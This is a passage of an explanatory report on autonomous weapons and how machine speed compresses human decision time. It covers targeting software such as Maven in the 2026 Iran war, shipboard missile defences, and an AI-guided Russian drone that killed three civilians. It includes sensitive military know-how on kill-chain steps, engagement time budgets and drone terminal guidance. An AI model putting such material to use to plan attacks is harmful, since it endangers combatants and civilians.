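# Autonomous weapons and military decision time: how machine speed affects human control

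## What autonomous weapons are and why armed forces value speed

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used crude versions for generations, since a landmine fits this definition. The subject has become more urgent because some software now finds and ranks targets faster than a headquarters staff can study them, and some weapons detect and fire faster than anyone can react. Both developments change how long people have to judge an attack before it happens. Soldiers, lawyers and governments disagree about whether this change is mostly dangerous or mostly useful.

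### Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and piloted drones

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains how an autonomous weapon works. Its sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. When the measurements match a "target profile", for instance the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. Its operators decide to send it over an area, but no person selects the particular radar it attacks.

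A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. Militaries have had software of this general kind since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The early programs relied on complex decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from data. Israel's decision-support system Gospel processes drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to locate buildings, tunnels and other objects that the army might strike. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any destructive action. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in targeting, is also a decision-support system.

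A person steers a remotely piloted drone over a radio link, chooses the target and orders the attack. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that explodes on its target, worked in nearly the same way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes them as largely piloted by a person until the final dive, when onboard guidance could pursue the chosen target even if the link failed. Under the ICRC's definition, this automatic guidance does not make the Switchblade an autonomous weapon, because a person has already chosen the target.

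The boundaries between the categories are unclear, mostly because a weapon may be able to do more than its users let it do. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so the drone could be an autonomous weapon but reportedly isn't used as one. On 4 September 2026, states at UN talks in Geneva agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. The description goes by capability, covering any system that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operator.

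The legal scholar Aurel Sari sees a problem with that choice. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he points out that armed forces increasingly link sensors, computers and weapons in networks, where the parts that find, check and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. He argues that the wording, read literally, could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it can supply data for such an attack. Some decision-support software would then count as part of an autonomous weapon.

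### The steps of an attack

An engagement is a sequence of actions that ends in an attack, and soldiers often call it a "kill chain", as the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) explains. A common American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The target might be a truck-mounted rocket launcher that drives out of a wood, stops in a field, fires and leaves.

An analyst *finds* the launcher by noticing a new truck in video from a surveillance drone, or by checking a shape that software has flagged. To *fix* it, the analyst confirms that the truck is a launcher and not a crane or a fuel lorry, and works out its coordinates, perhaps with help from radar or intercepted radio traffic. A sensor operator then *tracks* it by keeping the camera on it in case it moves. The *target* step involves the most people. Planners match a weapon to the launcher and estimate what the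 blast would do to the farmhouse nearby, a lawyer may advise, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. A missile crew then *engages* the launcher. Afterwards, analysts study new pictures to *assess* whether the launcher was destroyed, whether anyone else was hurt, and whether to fire again.

Software can now do some of the work at nearly every step of an attack. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists spotting and tracking objects, matching weapons to targets, estimating harm to civilians and assessing strikes among the tasks that AI tools perform or assist. An autonomous weapon changes the process more drastically because, once its crew has launched it, it finds, chooses and strikes the target itself. People therefore have to exercise any judgement before the launch, when they do not yet know which specific target it will strike.

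As an invented example, suppose the launcher will stay in the field for twelve minutes and an analyst notices it two minutes after it stops. The missile needs three minutes to arrive, so the last useful moment to launch is minute nine. That leaves seven minutes of *decision time*, the time between learning of a threat or target and the last moment at which a choice about it still matters. If identifying and locating the launcher takes four minutes and preparing the missile takes one, someone has two minutes to examine the case and approve or reject the attack. The time a person actually spends on that examination is the *review time*.

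Now suppose software identifies and locates the truck in one minute instead of four. The commander could use the three minutes saved to extend the review from two minutes to five, or keep the review at two minutes and spend the other three on the next target. The software does not determine which happens, and much of the argument about military speed depends on it. A crew under missile attack has less choice, because the missile's speed and the distance at which radar detects it fix the decision time.

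### The OODA loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, gave the usual explanation of why speed wins fights. He described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which soldiers call the "OODA loop". Each side runs its own cycle, and each side's actions change what the other has to observe.

If the launcher's enemy needs fifteen minutes to hit it after noticing it, every missile arrives after the launcher has left. The launcher's crew is acting inside its opponent's cycle, because the situation changes before the opponent can respond to it. If the enemy cuts the fifteen minutes to nine, the positions reverse. The crew has to leave before it has fired, scatter, or set out decoys, and each hurried change leaves it less sure of what is going on. Boyd hoped that a side able to act inside its opponent's cycle repeatedly would leave that opponent responding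 to events that were already over.

Boyd meant more than pace. He thought that orientation shapes every other step in the loop. In this step, people use their training, experience and expectations to make sense of what they have observed. If a staff has mistaken a crane for a launcher, going through the loop faster only means that it hits the crane sooner.

Decision-support software affects this step. Wood and colleagues find that it contributes mainly to observing and orienting, where it assembles a picture of the situation from scattered data, and then to deciding, where it generates and ranks courses of action. Casual accounts of Boyd's ideas tend to omit that a staff that speeds up its loop this way may also be handing part of its orienting to the software.

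### In, on and out of the loop

The usual labels for a person's role in an attack also come from the image of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches them to the Pentagon's categories roughly as follows.

| Position | What the person can do | Pentagon category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must choose the target, or a specific group of targets, before the weapon engages | Semi-autonomous | A guided missile that an operator fires at a chosen tank |
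| On the loop | Can watch engagements under way and stop them | Operator-supervised autonomous | A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode |
| Out of the loop | Can do neither after activation | Autonomous | The Harpy |

The formal US definition of "autonomous" is broader than the last row suggests. As given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further input, so it can cover a supervised gun as well as an unsupervised drone.

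The labels describe whether a person can approve an attack, stop it, or do neither, but not how much time the person has. A person in the loop may have two hours to study a target or two seconds. Limited time is a more serious problem for a person on the loop. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) illustrates this with the Phalanx, a US Navy gun that can engage incoming missiles automatically because waiting for a sailor's approval could mean losing the ship. Leys writes that once events move faster than people can react, a supervisor is "at best irrelevant and at worst dangerous".

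A commander who is out of the loop may still have had days to decide on an attack. Before launching a Harpy, staff can study the area, the radars in it and the civilians near them. The ICRC holds that the law requires something like this, because commanders must satisfy themselves in advance that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it stays active, would be lawful. But the facts can change during the long gap between that judgement and the strike.

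Approvals can become outdated in the same way when a person is nominally in the loop. In a hypothetical case published by Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. This raises the question of whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, since the commander assessed a formation and not individual vehicles. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks drew a related distinction in September 2026 between a group of targets that the attackers have themselves determined and a class of objects from which the system chooses. The tanks were in the first category when the swarm was launched and had moved towards the second by the time it arrived.

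The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objects to the labels for a different reason, according to Leys. It says they draw attention to the computer and away from how people and computers divide the work, which can vary between tasks and change during a mission. Others prefer to require "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for its effects.

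### The dispute over speed

Machine speed raises three distinct concerns, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

One risk is that people will approve attacks without judging them. The underlying tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, is to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Wood and colleagues argue that software which nominates targets lets people offload their weightiest decision, and that the way a program presents a recommendation can incline them to accept it even when the choice remains entirely theirs. According to the RUSI commentary, people and machines that depend on each other but work at different speeds risk "technology driving human decision-making rather than enabling it".

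Rivals may also delegate decisions to machines because each fears being the slower side, even if neither wants to delegate. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have said that competitors' choices might compel the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Leys describes autonomy as both a cause and an effect of faster warfare, so when one side adopts it to keep up, the other comes under more pressure to act quickly.

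A final concern is that opposing machines may interact before anyone can stop them. Leys compares such weapons to the trading programs that critics have blamed for "flash crashes", in which algorithms get caught in rounds of selling that end before humans understand what is happening. Writers on the subject call the military version a "flash war". Each side can test its own system but not how it will interact with the enemy's, and Leys expects that lessons from one pair of systems may not apply to their successors.

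Supporters of speed argue first that it protects people. A ship that waits for human approval before defending itself may sink with its crew. If rockets are being fired at a town, software that finds the launcher minutes sooner can shorten the attack by that much. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government also argued that automated identification, tracking and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Autonomy can also help against jamming. A remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link may miss or crash, whereas one with some autonomy can still reach the target its operator chose.

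Defenders of autonomous weapons can also point to how armed forces use them now. The ICRC, which wants binding new limits, reports that militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the notable exception. Supporters see this as evidence that commanders can confine machine speed to places where it does little harm. The ICRC is less reassured because it sees those constraints loosening. Some objections also don't apply to every weapon. Wood and colleagues, who are critical of software that recommends targets, think that weapons that become autonomous only in the last stretch of an attack raise the narrower concern of whether they work reliably.

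Speed can also give people more time to think. If software had detected the launcher as soon as it stopped, the commander would have had nine minutes to decide instead of seven. Leys observes that machines cannot die. A commander with no crew at risk can therefore order a drone to hold its fire and take a second look where a frightened soldier might shoot. Analysts who no longer have to watch every hour of empty road can spend that time examining a truck that might be a crane.

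## How targeting software shortens the path from detection to strike

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from Palantir's demonstrations and from officers who championed it, so its functions are better documented than its performance.

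### From sensor data to a strike order

Maven automatically gathers the material that analysts search for targets, such as drone video, radar images and intercepted signals. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Staff used to collect this material by hand, sometimes from printouts made at terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that collecting the data took 97 percent of the time and left 3 percent for analysing it.

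Software also does the first search of the video. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. The models can fail for ordinary reasons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

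Maven then plots the detection on a map with its other data about the place, a step called data fusion. An analyst might see the picture of the launcher, radio signals from the same field and the nearest friendly unit on one screen. A large language model (Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war) lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. All this runs automatically, but only after a unit has carefully set it up. In *The Brain of the Battlefield*, Blanco (2026) quotes Major Jeffrey Wilson of the US Army's V Corps, who warns that a badly aligned system may produce outputs that are "inconsistent or not actionable".

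A detection becomes a target nomination when an analyst or the software proposes attacking the object. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user picks a detected object from the screen. During the Iran war, the software apparently suggested hundreds of targets itself, with coordinates and in order of importance, according to a Washington Post report summarised by the technology site The Decoder. Working down a ranked list is a different job from searching a map, because the software's ranking determines what the analyst looks at first.

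Maven next proposes a weapon, using an algorithm that ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they need. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that the software also factors in stockpiles and past performance against similar targets, and that it uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If so, some military lawyers may now be checking first assessments that they would once have written themselves.

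A person chooses among the weapons, and Maven forwards the request through the chain of command, which has to approve it. A user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this sequence used to require "about eight or nine systems", and that people moved detections between them by hand. After a strike, the software can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

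People still judge whether the label is right and whether to attack, and much of the time saved would otherwise go to fetching, copying and forwarding information. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That would follow if the savings were purely clerical, but CSIS also counts quick validation of the software's labels among the benefits, and validation is part of the review. CSIS gives no error rates for the old process or the new one, so it has not shown that rigor and judgment are preserved.

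### Latency and throughput

"Faster targeting" can mean lower *latency*, the time one target takes to pass from detection to strike, or higher *throughput*, the number of targets a headquarters gets through in an hour. General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, was talking about latency in 2000 when he said, according to the research site Vision of Humanity, that he wanted to destroy newly found targets within "single-digit minutes".

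Delays matter outside targeting too. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, told senators about the first day of the Iran war, when Iranian defences threatened his drones and other aircraft. Human operators would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to pass on top-secret intelligence, HeliOps magazine reports. His staff automated the transfer and moved people from handling every step to being "on the loop".

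A headquarters can improve latency without improving throughput, and vice versa. Ten teams that each spend an hour on a target produce ten targets an hour. Adding ten more teams doubles the throughput, but each target still takes an hour. Automatic forwarding can cut twenty minutes from the path to a strike even if the headquarters handles only one target a day.

Speed matters for different reasons against mobile and fixed targets. If a launcher is about to drive away, a slow process means no attack at all. A command bunker will usually still be there the next day, so the hurry comes mostly from commanders who want to hit many fixed targets at once, before the enemy can recover or hide anything movable.

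The number of targets in progress at any moment is throughput multiplied by latency. At 1,000 targets an hour and six minutes each, a headquarters would have 100 open cases. No single officer could follow them all, even though six minutes might be a reasonable time for each one. The average time available to review a target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the time each has, divided by the number of targets, so it shrinks when the number of targets grows faster than the number of reviewers.

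### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, refined Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practise finding possible targets, filtering out unlawful ones and firing. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so soldiers soon used each new version.

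Probasco compares the corps with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in American history. She reports that the corps matched the cell's performance with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the cell. Her team interviewed participants and watched one development exercise, but she withholds operational details because the system is in use, and she does not say how anyone measured performance. She is also comparing an exercise with a war, where civilians may live near the targets.

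An article from Newcastle University (2026) retells this result less accurately, describing the corps as "reducing a team of 2,000 to just 20". The 2,000 people worked in a different organisation two decades earlier. The corps showed under exercise conditions that a small cell with new software could match a far larger one without it.

One targeting officer reportedly went from signing off about 30 targets an hour without Maven to 80 with it. Because these figures describe one person, the higher rate means less time per target, an average of 45 seconds instead of two minutes. It is less clear whether the officer also thought less about each one. If most of the two minutes went on switching between programs, the officer could have exercised as much judgement in 45 seconds.

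Army leaders want to go much further, according to Probasco, with firing units making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in one hour. A single commander who made all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. A cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing but review and nobody checked a colleague's work. If two people had to examine every target, each would have 36 seconds. If one commander had to approve every case, that commander would again have only 3.6 seconds for each, however many people had already reviewed it.

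The goal is a little less alarming than it looks, because the 1,000 decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. Suppose the cell rejects 800 candidates in 30 seconds each, perhaps because the supposed launcher is clearly a bus. That uses 24,000 of its 72,000 seconds and leaves four minutes of one person's time for each of the other 200. The result depends on how good the detections are and whether the cases that seem obvious really are. It also depends on staffing, since giving all 1,000 candidates five minutes of one person's attention would take 84 reviewers, far more than 20 but far fewer than 2,000.

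### The pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. CSIS reports that the Maven targeting software helped with these strikes and that their number was a tenfold increase over what was possible before it existed.

That pace did not last. Central Command counted more than 1,250 targets over the first two days, according to CBS News' *Satellite images show Iranian sites before and after airstrikes*. Stanley gave a total of 2,000 AI-assisted targets within 96 hours in a sworn declaration, whose authenticity Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed. Central Command's total was more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity.

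| Period from 28 February | Targets struck by US forces | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First two days | More than 1,250 | 2 minutes 18 seconds |
| First 96 hours | About 2,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| To 9 April | More than 13,000 | About 4½ minutes |

These intervals measure throughput, not review time. If 20 people had been on duty around the clock to check the first day's targets, each target could have had 29 minutes of one person's attention. If one officer had approved them all as they came up, each would have had less than a minute and a half. An officer who approved a target in January would not have faced that time pressure.

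Commanders insist that people made the important decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans would always decide what to shoot, what not to shoot and when, RTÉ reports. He also said AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days "into seconds". Retired officers described similar benefits to Task & Purpose. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled leaving a great deal of intelligence "on the floor" for lack of analysts. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, said the important question is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it.

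Cooper's assurance covers who decides but not how long they have to decide, and he did not say which processes now take seconds. Faster data searches would give commanders more time, but if the processes include checking whether a building is correctly identified in the database, commanders have lost a safeguard. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics warned of the second possibility at a Washington hearing on 16 September 2026.

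### What planners had done before the war

Much of the work behind the first day's strikes came earlier. Free Russia Forum's *NYT and WSJ* (2026), a digest of American newspaper reports, describes how Israeli officials regularly travelled to Washington to plan, while Israeli intelligence gathered targeting information inside Iran and shared it with the United States. An American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the allies had divided the work, each with its own objectives, and that Israel took responsibility for strikes on Iran's leaders.

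A Palantir executive claimed that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and took one person two weeks for the Iran war, according to an opinion piece from the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. His company sells the software, and the piece contains other claims that are hard to believe. Even if his figures are right, one person working twelve hours a day for two weeks would have had about ten minutes per target, seven times the 86-second interval between strikes.

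His claim also implies that a headquarters with enough analysts and half a year could produce such a list by the old method. But Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. Both may be right. A military could deliver a large opening strike before Maven, but it probably could not prepare one quickly with few people and then find more targets during the fighting.

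The multiples cited for Maven don't settle this, because they measure different things. CSIS's tenfold increase refers to targets struck. Probasco's comparison is a hundredfold difference in staff. The executive's numbers imply that labour fell by a factor of at least 650. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. None of these figures comes with a published method.

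The slower pace after the first day suggests that forces were working through a prepared list, but it could also reflect crews needing to rest and rearm, and commanders choosing to hit the most important fixed sites first. Software probably mattered more later, when the military needed new targets and had to decide which old ones to strike again.

A RUSI guest commentary distinguishes prepared attacks from improvised ones. Before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, planners had confirmed every pairing of weapon and target. In 2026, the commentary argues, compressing the cycle to seconds removed the time when someone would have checked whether the data was still current, and it links this to a mistaken strike on a school. The argument is persuasive for targets that surfaced during the fighting. But if planners had put a building on the list weeks before the war, they had time to check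 it and failed to do so, and a slower first day would not have fixed that failure.

### The "11 minutes and 23 seconds"

Several publications have repeated that the strike on Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from start to finish. This is the most precise timing to come out of the war, but also one of the least reliable. It appears to come from an article that the Al Habtoor Research Centre, which has Emirati ties, published on 3 March without giving a source for the figure.

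The article describes a single drone firing two Hellfire missiles at Khamenei on his way to a mosque for dawn prayer, with no other losses. It claims that Claude first spent 90 minutes analyzing data that would have taken 328 analysts 100 days, so even by the article's own account, the timing must have started late. It also gives the same accuracy, 98.7 percent, for the translations from Persian and the predicted route.

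Nearly every checkable detail conflicts with the Wall Street Journal's reconstruction, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The Journal interviewed American and Israeli officials, studied satellite images and videos, and found that Israeli F-15s took off at about 7:30 a.m. and that dozens of munitions began to land at about 9:40, when Khamenei was at home with his family. The flight and the missiles' descent alone took more than eleven times as long as the supposed kill chain. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm, lists four members of his family and at least three employees among the victims.

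The story spread anyway, and its details changed. As early as 1 March, an unsourced article on the cryptocurrency site MEXC had described a killing "completely dominated" by AI. The Al Habtoor article added the numbers, including "0.12 billion satellite-imagery packets". *From Gotham City to Tehran via the Silent Holy City*, a blog post by Dasmortes (2026), changed these to about 120 million documents, and *Operations Absolute Resolve and Epic Fury*, a brief by Singh (2026) from an Indian defence institute, changed them to 120 million satellite images. Singh's footnote for the 328 analysts cites an article in The Times but links to the Al Habtoor website. In May, *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran*, a Nikkei column by Akita (2026), repeated the figure of 11 minutes and 23 seconds and credited the centre. Readers who saw the figure in several places could easily have thought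 it had been independently confirmed.

Al-Quds' *Behind the Scenes of 'The Knockout Blow'* (2026) also cites a Hebrew press report that the attack lasted no more than 40 seconds. That could conceivably be the time between the first and last explosions, but it would not show how long anyone deliberated.

A better estimate of the latency starts the evening before, when the CIA learned that senior officials would meet at Khamenei's office on Saturday morning and that he would be there, according to a New York Times report cited by ASL19 (2026). The allies had planned to attack at night and changed the timing. The first impact came roughly half a day after that discovery, but the strike relied on more than two decades of work by Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, which had tracked Iran's leaders and mapped their routines. The Journal reports that the unit's analysts increasingly relied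 on AI in that work to sift through intercepted phone calls.

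## Weapons that must act faster than a person can

A warship's crew may have half a minute to stop a missile, however good the ship's software is, whereas the planners who killed Khamenei had about half a day to act on the CIA's discovery.

### The time budget of a defensive engagement

The time until impact is the distance at which defenders detect a missile divided by the missile's speed. The defenders need part of that time to confirm the detection, aim, fire and hit the missile at a safe distance. A person has only the remaining time to decide whether to fire.

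Against a missile that skims the sea, the curve of the Earth usually limits the detection range. Radar waves bend only slightly towards the surface, so even a very powerful radar cannot see a low missile beyond the horizon. A standard approximation, with heights in metres, is:

distance in kilometres ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 90 seconds. One flying at 850 metres per second takes about 32 seconds.

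Invented but plausible figures show how much of this time a crew could use. Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 3 kilometres away, its interceptors fly at 900 metres per second, and its equipment needs ten seconds to confirm the track and launch. If the crew wants a second try, it needs another five seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed and to fire again.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
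|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 92 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Decision time with one interceptor | 79 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Left for a person after the equipment's ten seconds | 69 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Left for a person if the ship is to have a second try | 58 seconds | None |

In the last case, the first interceptor has to launch about nine seconds after detection, but the equipment alone takes ten, so even instant approval by the captain would come too late. The captain could instead fire two interceptors together, which uses an extra missile but preserves the 16 seconds.

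Sixteen seconds might be enough for an alert officer watching one missile. If four arrived at once and the officer judged them in turn, there would be four seconds for each. The officer can also have less time than this, because a radar may not pick out a small missile among the waves as soon as it crosses the horizon.

Airborne radar can give a fleet more warning. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 kilometres for the same missile, which would give the fleet more than four and a half minutes against the faster one, provided that the radar can detect it that far away. The time available therefore depends partly on what equipment a navy has bought and where it has placed it.

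### How automatic defences operate

The Phalanx gun defends a ship in the last few seconds before a missile would hit. In automatic mode, its radar searches for approaching objects, and its computer checks whether their speed and course make them a threat to the ship. The gun then fires while the radar tracks both the target and the bullets, so that the computer can correct the aim. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres. A missile at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in five seconds, and one at 850 metres per second in less than two.

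Sailors decide when to switch the gun to automatic and can block off directions in which it must not fire. They can also order it to hold fire, for example if a friendly helicopter is about to land. But once the gun has started firing at a missile, that order comes too late to correct most mistakes.

Aegis, the US Navy system that connects a ship's radar to its longer-range missiles, gives officers more choice. They write rules that describe contacts by features such as speed, height, direction and distance. When a contact matches a rule, the system alerts the crew, prepares a launch for approval, or fires automatically, depending on the rule. A captain might let the ship fire automatically at anything fast and low coming from one direction, but require approval for every shot at an aircraft. Officers can change the rules during a watch and can block a launch if they anticipate it.

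The ground-based Patriot system protects troops, cities and airfields. Its software sorts radar tracks into aircraft and different kinds of missile, mainly by how they move. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends an engagement and an operator launches the interceptor, whereas in automatic mode the system launches the interceptor unless an operator intervenes. Crews have more reason to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles because they have less time to respond. A missile descending at 1,500 metres per second covers 100 kilometres in 67 seconds, while an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes nearly seven minutes.

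The power to stop a launch is useful only if the operator has grounds to doubt the software. Leys notes that Patriot operators were trained to trust the software when threats required faster reactions than a human's, and he links this training to the batteries' friendly-fire accidents in the Iraq War. Manual control is also dangerous. The crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was using it when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

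With all these systems, people make most of their decisions before an attack, and they decide about categories of objects. A crew that permits automatic fire at fast, low-flying objects has judged that nothing innocent nearby is likely to fit that description. That is easier to judge on the open sea than near an airport.

### Final guidance and jamming in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine also complete attacks automatically, but they are far slower than missiles. A pilot typically flies one by watching video from its camera. On drones with final guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, such as a truck, and the onboard computer stores what that part of the image looks like. It then searches each new frame for the closest match and measures how far the truck is from where it should appear. The computer steers to correct the difference many times a second until impact.

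This method, called tracking, keeps the pilot's choice of target, but it can go wrong if smoke hides the truck or a similar one drives past. A different program, called a detector, looks for anything that resembles the trucks in its training images, and it can select one that no person has seen. Both programs can run on the same small computer, so a software update may take a drone from final guidance to autonomous targeting.

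Drones usually need final guidance because the radio link fails. A jammer near the target drowns out the pilot's signal most effectively as the drone approaches, since the drone is then close to the jammer and far from the pilot. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when the drone descends. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Once its pilot has pointed it at a target, it will hit the target through heavy jamming even if the pilot loses contact. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells add-on guidance modules for cheaper drones.

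Reaction time matters much less here. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and pilots steered drones all the way to their targets long before final guidance became common. Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot interrupt. Since the cable doesn't make pilots react faster, its use suggests that the armies are trying to protect the link.

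Some drones combine machine vision with a person at the controls. In June 2025, Ukrainians found a Russian Shahed long-range attack drone with a camera, a machine-vision module and a radio modem, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* (2025). An operator could steer it from as far as 150 kilometres away. Finding an AI module in a wreck therefore doesn't establish that the drone chose its own target.

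### The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, died in hospital. Two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, later died of their injuries.

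Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, had already reported that Russia was using an autonomous version of the Molniya there in large numbers. She warned that it might get past conventional drone detectors. Many of these detectors work by picking up radio signals, and Ukrainian officials said that none of the roughly six drones in the 6 July group was transmitting any.

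Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Investigators who studied wreckage from this attack and others in the city found cameras and small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, but no antennas that would have let an operator steer the drones. Ukrainian officials said the computer from this attack was unencrypted, so they could see stored pictures of the terrain, which helped the drone stay on course. They could also see code listing the kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

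People picked the petrol station, prepared the route, trained the software on certain objects and decided when to launch. According to the investigators, the software followed the landmarks and was then supposed to choose an exact target at the station, most likely a propane tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The software had less freedom than the article's headline suggests, but a weapon that chooses its own exact target is still autonomous under the usual definition.

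The evidence is good but incomplete. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the newspaper's article. Reporters saw debris from two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that their computers were Jetson Orins. Accounts differ slightly on where the modules were found. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered modules from the attack itself, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions modules found in the wreckage of other Russian drones.

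The missing antennas make remote control unlikely, but a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need a link to an operator either. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The target list in the code seems stronger evidence, because the module costs a few hundred dollars and has many uses. Ukrainian intelligence found the same model of module in a Russian cruise missile in August, The Insider reports. But the public description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war.

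It is also unclear whether the drone had selected a target when it hit the wall. Propane tanks are its presumed target because of its training and destination. Nothing suggests that the software identified the three victims as targets. They died because the drone failed to get round a building that a pilot with a working video link might have avoided, and because someone had sent it to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials say Russia was aiming these test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. An operator who confirmed the tank on a screen would still have been approving an attack on that petrol station.

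### Earlier claims of autonomous killing

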